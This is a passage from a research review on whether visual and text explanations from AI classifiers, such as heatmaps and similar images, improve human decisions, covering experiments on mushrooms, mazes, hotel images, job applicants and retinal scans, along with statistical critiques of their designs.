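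The true effect may also be the same online and at the festival. Suppose explanations shifted trust by 0.25 standard deviations online and by 0.15 at the festival. With 410 people online and 328 at the festival, each sample split into two equal groups, the standard errors would be about 0.10 and 0.11, so the first effect would be significant and the second would not. But the effects would differ by only 0.10, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 0.15. To show that the setting mattered, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

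If trust rose for some mushrooms and fell for others, as in the example of the ratings that cancel out, that would also explain why decisions improved without higher average trust. The third experiment supports this idea, at least for decisions.

In that experiment, reported in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of the display had helped. Many festival visitors had said they found Grad-CAM hard to understand and had mostly looked at the similar images. The researchers assigned 501 people online to four groups, which saw the plain app, Grad-CAM alone, similar images alone, or a new concept-based display. Like Grad-CAM, the new display marked regions of the photograph, but it linked them to named mushroom-related concepts so that users would not have to guess what the classifier had found there.

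Similar images improved decisions the most, and Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than researchers had expected. The gain in the first two experiments could therefore have come mainly from the similar images, although this is an inference, because nobody in the third experiment saw the combined display. The same research project supports both the claim that visual explanations improved decisions about mushrooms and the seemingly contradictory claim that Grad-CAM maps do little for lay users.

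The effect also varied between mushrooms. While choosing the photographs, the researchers had sorted the explanations into reassuring ones and ones that raised concerns, such as a heatmap that highlighted only the background. Similar images and the concept-based display seemed to work best when a reassuring explanation came with a correct prediction or a worrying one with a wrong prediction. In those cases, they gave people a reason to accept good advice or reject bad advice, which would improve decisions without necessarily making people trust the app more overall.

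The evidence for better decisions is fairly strong, since it comes from two experiments with more than 700 people in very different settings. But both experiments used the same app and classifier and some of the same photographs, so they do not show that the gain would carry over to other tasks. The team's overview also reports that the gain was statistically significant, but not how large it was.

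### Proxy tasks and understanding

Many researchers use a task about the AI, such as predicting its answer, as a convenient stand-in, or proxy task, for the real decision. They assume that people who understand an AI will also use its advice better.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether proxy tasks and subjective ratings predict how people perform when they make decisions with an AI's help. They ran two online experiments and one in-person study in which participants thought aloud. Some participants did a proxy task, predicting the AI's decisions from its explanations, while others made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance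 either, even when they gave the ratings after the decision task.

Results on proxy tasks and real tasks can differ partly because the tasks have different right answers. In a proxy task, participants predict the AI's answer, so the right answer is whatever the AI outputs. If a heatmap highlights a bird's green wing and a participant correctly predicts that the AI will answer "lorikeet", that counts as a success even when the bird is another species of parrot. In the real task of identifying the bird, "lorikeet" would be wrong. A display that makes the AI's errors easy to predict and easy to believe would therefore do well on the proxy task and badly on the real one.

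This may be part of the reason Müller found more benefits in AI-focused tasks than in image-focused ones. The AI-focused results are still useful, since someone checking a classifier for bias needs to know what it will do, but they cannot replace evidence about decisions.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of outcome. Participants used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying the hotel room in a photograph. It returns a ranked list of similar rooms, and the user must work out which, if any, belong to the same hotel. Half of the 54 participants could press a button to see a heatmap of the regions that made two photographs similar. Each participant tried to identify four photographs, two easy and two hard, and could name several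 hotels in ranked order. The score was 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and so on, down to 0 if it was missing.

| Outcome | Easy, no heatmap | Easy, heatmap | Hard, no heatmap | Hard, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time in seconds | 98 | 119 | 162 | 180 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.36 | 3.28 | 3.03 |

None of the differences between participants with and without heatmaps was significant. But when participants described how the search engine worked, those with heatmaps expressed less uncertainty and mentioned more often that it calculated similarity. They seem to have understood the AI better without making measurably better decisions. Among participants who knew more about AI, those with heatmaps were less confident on the hard photographs (a median of 3 instead of 4), although they did just as well.

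The null result for decisions is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help. The easy photographs could hardly have shown a benefit, because nearly everyone got them right without a heatmap. For the hard ones, the published estimates imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.21 around the difference of 0.06, which is consistent with a small loss or a considerable gain. Wazzan and colleagues calculated that 50 participants were enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but the usual formula for a simple comparison of two separate groups gives about 145.

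They also excluded seven people who had the button but never pressed it, which left 19 people with heatmaps and 26 without. Comparing the full groups would have measured the effect of offering a heatmap. The experiment instead compared people who chose to use one with a group that still included anyone who would have ignored the button. After the exclusion, the groups also differed somewhat in their knowledge of AI. Ten of the 19 knew a lot about it, compared with 11 of the 26, and such people did better on the hard photographs whether or not they had heatmaps.

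### Choosing a comparison group

Two studies that measure the same outcome can still reach different conclusions because they compare the explanation group with different baselines. The table uses invented figures for a task with two possible answers. In every row, people who get AI advice with a heatmap are right in 74% of cases.

| Comparison | Correct | Heatmap group by comparison | What the difference reflects |
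|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 24 points better | the person's skill, the advice and the heatmap |
| People without AI | 65% | 9 points better | the advice and the heatmap |
| People with AI advice alone | 72% | 2 points better | the heatmap |
| People with AI advice and random highlighting | 74% | no different | whether the heatmap marks the right places |
| People with AI advice and a confidence score | 77% | 3 points worse | a heatmap instead of a score |
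| The AI without a human | 80% | 6 points worse | leaving the decision to a person |

An author could use these figures to call the heatmap very helpful, slightly helpful, useless or harmful, because each row measures something different. Only the comparison with AI advice alone shows the effect of the explanation.

Chance is the easiest standard to beat, and it is not always 50%, even with two options. If 70% of the mushrooms in a test are poisonous, someone who calls every mushroom poisonous will be right 70% of the time without looking at them.

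A comparison with people who have no AI measures the benefit of the whole system, but most of that benefit may come from the advice. In the invented example, the advice accounts for seven of the nine points. Similarly, Haag's average effect is 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but 0.09 compared with advice alone. A study without an advice-only group can therefore report a large benefit from "explainable AI" even if the explanation contributed nothing.

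Random highlighting works like a placebo in a drug trial. Any coloured overlay might make people look at the image for longer or make the AI seem more sophisticated. In the table, random patches raise accuracy as much as a real heatmap does, so the two-point gain came from showing any overlay at all. Few experiments include this test, and Haag's average does not include it.

A confidence score is easy to display, so it is useful to know that it does better than a heatmap. But the heatmap's three-point loss to the score does not show that the heatmap did harm, because the heatmap group had no score. Measuring what a heatmap adds requires showing both groups the score. The mushroom researchers did this by giving probabilities for each species in both versions of Forestly. Their explanations improved decisions beyond what the probabilities alone achieved.

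Some researchers compare one explanation with another. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) altered chest X-rays so that a classifier would change its prediction about whether they showed pneumonia, and used the altered images as counterfactual explanations for laypeople. These did significantly better than two kinds of saliency map on trust, satisfaction and understanding of the AI. The comparison shows which display is preferable, but not whether any of them is better than no explanation. If a saliency map misled people, the counterfactual images could do better than it without being helpful themselves.

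The AI working without a human is the hardest standard in the table. The heatmap group falls six points short of it and the group with advice alone falls eight points short, so the heatmap narrows the gap by two points. The gap arises because people sometimes overrule correct advice. This comparison might be a reason to remove the person if the AI could take over the task completely, but it is little help in deciding whether to show the heatmap when a person has to make the decision anyway.

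## Whether the explanation supplies what the task requires

An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information that the person needs and does not already have. Suppose two radiologists miss the same tumour. One never noticed the small shadow behind a rib, and the other noticed it but took it for a scar. A heatmap over the shadow would help the first radiologist by showing her where to look, but it would do little for the second, who needed to know how a tumour differs from a scar. Heatmaps could therefore bring a clear benefit in an experiment where most errors were oversights and no benefit in one where most were misreadings, even with the same AI and the same control group.

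Müller gives a similar explanation for the mixed results of saliency maps, which show where the AI found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. Her 2024 review therefore sorted the studies by the question participants answered and by what they had to work out, which she calls the cognitive requirement.

### Results by task

| What people had to do | Focus | Example | Result with saliency maps |
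|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a bias or bug | AI | judging whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore | fairly consistent benefits |
| Learn how the AI succeeds | AI | predicting its answers for two similar kinds of leaf | benefits, in two publications |
| Understand why the AI fails | AI | predicting when it will confuse two species of fox | no benefit, and harm in one study |
| Classify easy images | image | deciding whether an everyday object matches a label | no convincing benefit |
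| Classify hard images | image | telling bird species apart, reading medical scans | usually no benefit, sometimes harm |
| Learn a category | image | studying similar species with the map as feedback | benefits, in two publications |

Saliency maps suit bias detection because the part of the image a classifier relies on often reveals the fault, as it did with the classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses by their faces and hairstyles. In two of the studies, participants decided whether to recommend an image classifier for sale. With saliency maps, they recommended biased classifiers less often and sound ones more often, although they did not reject the biased ones completely. One of these studies also varied the fault, and found that the maps led to more realistic judgements when the classifier relied on a misleading cue in the image, but not when its training labels were wrong,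 a fault that has no location in the image.

Category learning is the only image-focused task with consistent benefits. A beginner learning to tell two similar birds apart may not know whether to look at the beak or the wing. In the category-learning studies, people saw the maps as feedback during training and did better on a later test.

Ordinary image classification is different because people usually know where to look already. They can find the lorry in a photograph without a heatmap. Heatmaps did not help people estimate the exact age of a face, where they could presumably see the wrinkles but could not convert them into a number. The maps also did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines. Two studies reported benefits in simple classification, but they compared the maps with chance. In one, the four possible answers had names like "class 1", so only the maps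 distinguished them.

This pattern is only suggestive, because few studies included more than one task and the studies also differed in other ways. The two kinds of task are also hard to separate, as Müller admits. She classed a study as image-focused if people judged whether a word matched part of an image, and as AI-focused if they accepted or rejected the AI's label for an image, though these are nearly the same activity.

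### One question with three different demands

The clearest case in Müller's review is a set of three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants had the same assignment in all three, which was to predict the class that the AI would choose. What they had to understand in order to do so was different each time:

- In the first experiment, the AI had a bias, and people had to detect it. Saliency maps helped.
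- In the second, the AI correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf, and people had to learn how it did so. Saliency maps helped.
- In the third, the AI often confused two similar species of fox, and people had to work out why. Saliency maps did not help.

Müller suspects that the fox maps were useless because they looked almost identical whether the AI was right or wrong. If the map highlights the fox's head in both cases, it doesn't help anyone predict the AI's answer.

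Colin and colleagues also tested highlighting that was unrelated to the AI and simply marked regions that stand out visually, such as a bright patch on a dark background. People predicted the AI's answers less accurately with this highlighting than with none. The gains from real saliency maps therefore came from their information about the AI, not from highlighting alone.

The three experiments support the idea of fit between explanation and task better than a comparison of unrelated studies does, because the question stayed the same. But the images and the AI's behaviour changed along with the cognitive demand, so the experiments do not completely isolate the effect of that demand. A publication from the following year reported the same three results, but the two teams shared several members.

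Nguyen and colleagues ran the corresponding test for image classification in 2021. Their heatmaps did not help people judge labels for everyday objects. For dog breeds, the heatmaps had no effect overall but lowered people's accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. Müller's explanation is that the heatmaps nudged laypeople who did not know the breeds into accepting the AI's answer. People with AI expertise gained no more from the heatmaps than anyone else.

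In that study, the AI's heatmaps were no more useful than highlighting based on the image alone, whereas in the experiments by Colin and colleagues they were clearly better. Knowing what evidence the AI used helped people predict what it would do, but apparently didn't help them recognise a dog.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

An explanation may need to do more than add relevant information. According to Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, which means determining whether it is correct. Their standard of success is the strict one that Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance, that person and AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

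1. To do better than the AI alone, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers. To do better than she would alone, she has to accept some right answers that she would not have found herself.
2. Without a way to check individual answers, she can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it. Blind trust gives her the AI's accuracy, and ignoring it gives her own.
3. She could solve every case herself as a check, but then the AI would save her no work.
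4. An explanation is therefore useful if it makes checking an answer much easier than finding one.
5. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by marking the words or pixels that counted most. Even a perfectly accurate description of this kind does not establish that the answer is right.
6. Most explanations will therefore fail to produce complementary performance.

Fok and Weld's main example of a useful explanation is a highlighted path through a maze. Finding the way out may take a long search, but anyone can follow a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

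The second step is too strong. People have other clues to whether an answer is right, such as their own confidence or the AI's confidence score. Fok and Weld list three tasks in which people achieved complementary performance with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Verification is therefore not necessary for complementary performance, although it may still be necessary for an explanation to add anything.

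They also allow exceptions to the fifth step. If a heatmap highlights an irrelevant background, the AI's reason may be so bad that the user can safely disregard its answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle a question of fact. Verification can also be partial or one-sided. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way to the exit. The argument does not apply to AI-focused work such as debugging, where a developer may need a faithful description of how the AI reached its answer.

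To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from published studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. They judged that it did in five tasks, all of which showed complementary performance. In the other 24 tasks, complementary performance was absent from 21 and occurred in three, where it also occurred without explanations.

This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged verifiability after the studies' results had been published. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they classed similar images as not allowing verification, although such images let people at least partly check a label. Four of the five successes also involved answering questions about text or general knowledge, and the only visual one was a maze.

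### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a paper first circulated as a preprint in 2022, add that people may not check an answer even when they could. They treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the benefit of checking against the mental effort. They put the idea in words, but a simple inequality captures it. A person checks the AI's answer if

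$$p \times d \times G > c$$

where $p$ is the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would then lead her to the right answer, $G$ is what a right answer is worth to her compared with a wrong one, and $c$ is the effort of checking, in the same units as $G$.

Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking would correct 90% of its errors, and a right answer earns her 50 cents. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. The costs in the table are invented.

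| Task and explanation | Effort without explanation | Effort with explanation | Does she check? | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 2 cents | 1 cent | yes, either way | none |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 20 cents | 4 cents | only with the explanation | falls |
| Hard maze, written directions | 20 cents | 18 cents | no, either way | none |

On this account, an explanation changes what people do only if it makes checking the AI's answer seem worth the effort when it otherwise wouldn't. An explanation may therefore have no effect because the task is so easy that people check anyway, or because using the explanation takes nearly as much work as the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people had to judge the nutritional content of a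 meal from a photograph, and the explanation was a list of ingredients that they had to assess in turn.

Explanations can also affect the other side of the inequality. A convincing display may make people think the AI is less likely to be wrong, which lowers $p$, so they check less. More serious consequences raise $G$ and give people more reason to check.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total, measuring overreliance on a simulated AI. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one the entrance led to. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. One group saw only the suggestion, while another also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

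The mazes were 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). In the table, a positive number means more overreliance under the first condition than under the second.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone, against highlighted path | easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion alone, against highlighted path | medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
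| Suggestion alone, against highlighted path | hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against bonus of 50 cents | hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Suggestion alone, against highlighted path, with bonuses | hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

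These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, 1.74 means someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 15% with the path.

Two separate experiments provide strong evidence that the highlighted path reduces overreliance in hard mazes. Accuracy in hard mazes also rose in the first experiment, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis. The evidence that the effect depends on difficulty is weaker. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the effects in hard and easy mazes at 1.6, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 3.7. This pattern fits the account's prediction, but it could be due to chance.

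The form of the explanation seems to matter a good deal. The written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone. So an explanation can contain everything the task requires and still fail to reduce overreliance because it takes too much work to use. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the group with written directions later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two forms.

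The researchers also tried to make errors impossible to miss. When the path crossed a wall, the rest of it turned blue, and the 15 people who saw this display accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Designers could rarely copy this, because the software has to detect the error first. It can detect that a line crosses a wall, but it has no comparable rule for deciding that a bird is not a lorikeet, and if it had one, it could withhold the wrong answer.

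In the experiment on rewards, 114 people solved some hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. Higher pay reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. But this result combines people who saw the path with people who did not, so it shows that incentives affect checking but not whether they change the effect of an explanation. In the invented example, cutting the reward from 50 cents to 10 would lower the expected gain to 1.8 cents, and the highlighted path would no longer make a difference in the hard maze.

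The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. The 76 participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the idea that people notice how much effort an explanation saves them.

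Unlike a heatmap over a photograph, a highlighted maze path can prove that an exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlights in image classification give incomplete information about how the AI reached its answer, and they leave open whether the account applies to such highlights.

### Testing the account on puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments that provide a later test of these ideas. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They inferred the rule behind the grid and picked the missing panel from eight options. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

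| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points. Adding the explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy further. One would expect this with the heatmaps, because they showed which parts of the puzzle affected the AI's answer, but a person needs to know what rule connects the panels.

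The results for the texts are harder to reconcile with the cost-benefit account, because the puzzles were difficult, participants earned money for each right answer, and checking a rule proposed in a text should be easier than solving the puzzle. One possible explanation is that participants had to put effort into translating the words back into shapes, as with the written directions in the maze. The texts may also have been poor, since the language model had solved only 10 of 16 such puzzles.

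The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups. Those who worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a text, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to the advice made no significant difference. But with 20 people per group and ten puzzles each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

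The third experiment used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read explanations by a language model got 72.5%, more than the AI alone. People given explanations written by human experts got only 55.5%.

The researchers suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal task, but that cannot fully explain the results, because the experts' explanations were verbal too. The experts' texts came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose task was one of the 24 in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld would have expected roughly the small gain from the experts' texts, but not the 24-point gain from the language model's texts. Either the language model's texts let people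 verify answers where the experts' texts did not, or people can benefit from an explanation without verifying the answer. The experiment cannot show which is true, because nobody measured how well people could check an answer with either text.

The puzzle and logic experiments also used different AI models and explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate any one cause. The logic questions involved no visual explanations, so the large gain there is not direct evidence about heatmaps.

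### Predicting fit before the result is known

Cognitive fit theory, which predates explainable AI, expresses the same general idea. It was developed to explain when people work better with tables and when with graphs. People can read an exact figure straight from a table and see a trend in a graph. If the format doesn't suit the task, they have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and lowers performance.

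In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) applied the theory to pictures of an image classifier's evidence. They showed 206 people online a cloud of highlighted pixels, a heatmap or a clean outline, and predicted that clearer pictures would suit the task better and increase confidence in the AI. Instead, they found that low clarity had a positive effect on trust. This shows how hard it is to predict which display will fit the task, but it does not refute the theory, which is mainly about performance.

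It is much easier to find a fit between explanation and task once the results are known. Müller placed medical scans among the difficult classification tasks, in which saliency maps usually do not help. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) then reported that heatmaps did help radiologists with chest X-rays. A supporter of the theory could reply that these radiologists needed to be shown where to look because they were searching for something they might overlook. That may well be true, but if the heatmaps had failed, the same person could have called the task a difficult classification.

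Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered plans for two experiments in which people answered questions from Wikipedia text while the AI highlighted its answer. They expected the explanations to matter more with five paragraphs of text than with one. When no large effect appeared, they stopped early and concluded that even five paragraphs had been too easy to skim. Participants' comments in one of the experiments support this, as at least 17 of the 57 people in the relevant group described skimming, scanning or searching. But the researchers judged the task too easy only after seeing the result, and Fok and Weld count a very similar task among their five successes.

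Researchers could prevent this by measuring fit separately. Before the main experiment, they could pay one group of people to judge whether each of the AI's answers is right, with or without the explanation, and record their speed and accuracy. The difference would show how much easier the explanation makes checking. The researchers could then use it to predict the explanation's effect on a second group, whose members choose whether to check. If a heatmap did not help the first group, then under this account it should not reduce overreliance in the second.

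Researchers could also vary the task within one experiment, using the same images, AI and heatmaps. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would search for a defect that is easy to overlook, and the other half would classify a defect that everyone can see. If the fit between explanation and task matters, the heatmap should help the first half more, which a test of the interaction between task and heatmap would show.

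Another test would be to move the highlights to the wrong places, which should hurt performance only when people need to know the location. In the age-estimation experiment, people did equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. In a visual quality-control task that Müller and colleagues simulated in 2024, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Cognitive fit would predict this difference, but the two experiments used different images and different people.

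## How often the AI is wrong, and whether the explanation reveals it

An explanation can prevent overreliance only when the AI gives wrong advice. The more often the AI is wrong, the more chances an explanation has to help by revealing the error, or to do harm by making the wrong advice more convincing. The error rate could therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies, but researchers use "error" and "accuracy" to mean several different things. Suppose an AI tells a doctor that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and a heatmap marks the lower left lung.

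- **Wrong advice:** this patient does not have pneumonia.
- **Error rate:** the AI is wrong on 20 of the 100 X-rays that the doctor sees.
- **Stated accuracy:** the manual says that the AI is right 95% of the time, which may be false or may hold only for other patients.
- **Faulty explanation:** the patient does have pneumonia, but in the right lung, so the heatmap marks healthy tissue.

Researchers can vary one kind of error without changing the others. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), they kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution, and the doctors did not know this. In most experiments, however, several kinds of error occur together, because wrong advice tends to come with a worse explanation, and people who see a lot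 of wrong advice stop believing the AI's stated accuracy.

### How the error rate changes the explanation effect

For a task with two possible answers, simple algebra shows how the error rate affects the result. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy over the cases shown, so the error rate is $1 - a$. People accept a share $p_R$ of the right advice and a share $p_W$ of the wrong advice. They can reach the right answer by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

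$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p_R + (1-a)(1-p_W)$$

Now add an explanation that changes $p_R$ by $C$ percentage points and $p_W$ by $W$ points. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new one gives the explanation effect:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = aC - (1-a)W$$

The table applies this to four invented explanations.

| What the explanation does | AI right in 90% of cases | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
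| People accept 5 points more of all advice | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| People accept 10 points less of the wrong advice only | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| People accept 5 points less of all advice | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| People accept 4 points more of the right advice and 8 more of the wrong | +2.8 | +0.4 | −2 |

A higher AI error rate can make an explanation look better or worse, depending on what the explanation does. If it makes people accept more advice whether or not the advice is right, it looks useful when the AI is usually right and useless when the AI is right half the time. An explanation that helps people tell wrong advice from right looks best when there are many errors to catch.

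The values in the bottom row change sign. When an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice, the benefit and harm cancel out at an AI accuracy of $a = W/(C+W)$, which is 8/12 or about 67% in this case. Two teams could test this explanation on the same kind of people and correctly report opposite results, a benefit with an AI that is right 90% of the time and a harm with one that is right 50% of the time.

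Rejecting wrong advice helps less when there are more than two options, because the person still has to find the right one. If someone rejects a wrong exit from a maze with four exits and then finds the right one half the time, the second term of the formula shrinks by half.

Researchers cannot derive $C$ and $W$ for a real heatmap from the algebra, but they can estimate both if they report results for right and wrong advice separately. The formula also treats $C$ and $W$ as fixed, although people who repeatedly encounter errors may start to use the explanation differently.

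### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can raise acceptance of wrong advice even when it contains a clue to the error. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 online experiment in which 218 people judged how well six applicants suited a job. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI. For three applicants, the score matched a benchmark set by six graduate students in occupational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

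Half of the participants also saw a feature bar chart, with one bar for each of five criteria, such as work experience and English skills. When the score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars downwards as well. In one chart, the final grade counted strongly against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade. Participants who compared this chart with the CV could have seen that the AI was wrong.

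People who saw the charts stayed closer to the AI's wrong scores than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. The charts made no detectable difference for the right scores. If we count staying close to a score as accepting it, $C$ was about zero and $W$ was positive, which lowers accuracy at any error rate. The charts made participants feel that they understood the AI better, but they were no more surprised by its wrong scores than the other group was.

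Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to expose the errors, although they noted in their registered plan that explanations might convince people instead. The result comes from an exploratory analysis. The article reports p < 0.001 for the difference between right and wrong scores, but the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, which is still significant. The errors were all large and in the same direction, and participants saw them in a block of three, so smaller or scattered errors might have had a different effect.

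Text explanations seem to persuade in a similar way. The 320 participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. A language model made its own predictions, which were right in 67% to 76% of cases, and wrote the explanations. In an analysis that was also exploratory, the researchers found that the explanations had raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

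The formula shows how people could follow the AI more often without a detectable change in accuracy. If people accepted correct and wrong predictions alike 5 percentage points more often, and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 2 points. With 80 people per kind of explanation and 20 decisions each, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be at least 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. The gain could even have disappeared if acceptance rose mainly for wrong predictions.

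### When saliency maps reveal errors

Müller's 2024 review found that saliency maps tend to help in AI-focused tasks when the AI is wrong, but in image-focused tasks when it is right. She considers this reversal plausible because the maps are used for different purposes. People checking an AI need to notice when it relies on the wrong thing, while people identifying a bird need to know which features matter, and a map of a wrong prediction may direct them to misleading ones.

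Several studies of AI-focused tasks asked people to predict the AI's answer or its accuracy, or to look for faults. Maps helped when the AI was wrong, but made no difference or did harm when it was right. In one study, maps helped people see that an AI relied on something it should ignore, but were less useful for confirming that it did not.

The task may produce part of this pattern. Someone predicting how an AI will label a photograph of a familiar object can name what she sees. She will be correct whenever the AI is, so a heatmap can improve her predictions only when the AI is wrong. Müller reports a related suggestion by Yang and colleagues that people assume the images they find easy are also easy for an AI, and that heatmaps correct this assumption.

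Even in AI-focused tasks, the maps do not reveal every error. In one study, they were more helpful for predicting the AI's wrong answers when someone had altered the image to fool it than when it had made an ordinary mistake. In another, they lowered performance when the AI had confused objects that look alike or had relied on a background that often appears with the object. The background result is surprising, since a heatmap over the background should be the easiest to recognise as suspicious, and it conflicts with an experiment in which maps helped people spot models that relied on misleading cues.

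The other half of the reversal has much less support. Müller cites five publications for the claim that maps help in image-focused tasks only when the AI is right. In four of them, people learned which features an AI used to classify images correctly. These four show that maps can help when the AI is right, but not what maps do when it is wrong. Two of the four also used the leaf task, in which people predicted the AI's answer, and Müller elsewhere counts this task as AI-focused. The only remaining support among the five is a study of medical diagnosis, although several other studies in her review support the related point that maps can make people accept wrong predictions.

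In that study, ten ophthalmologists examined 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*). They graded its severity on a five-level scale without help, with the AI's predicted grades, or with those grades and a heatmap. The table gives the average share of eyes with at least moderate disease that the doctors recognised (sensitivity) and the average share of other eyes that they correctly cleared (specificity).

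| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| AI grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| AI grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. The heatmap raised sensitivity by 1.2 points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points, and both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. If these changes were real, the heatmap would increase the number of correct decisions only where more than a third of the eyes had at least moderate disease. The mix of patients can therefore affect the result in the same way as the AI's error rate.

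The difference between patients was clearer for the exact grade, where support with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with the disease and reduced it for those without. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), another abstract of the same study with slightly different counts of doctors and images, gives the accuracy for diseased eyes. Doctors got 47.5% of the grades right alone, 56.9% with the AI's grades and 61.5% with the heatmap as well, while the AI alone got 57.5%. The heatmaps helped most when the AI's prediction was uncertain, the image was poor, or the eye had a feature doctors often overlook, such as laser treatment scars.

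According to Müller, the maps helped these doctors only when the AI was right, and sometimes led them to see disease in normal eyes. However, the published averages are split by whether the eye was diseased, not by whether the AI was right. A healthy eye has no lesion to mark, but a heatmap may highlight something anyway, and a doctor might then see disease there even though the AI had correctly graded the eye as healthy. Some of the loss could therefore come from misleading explanations of correct advice.

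### Heatmaps of a biased AI

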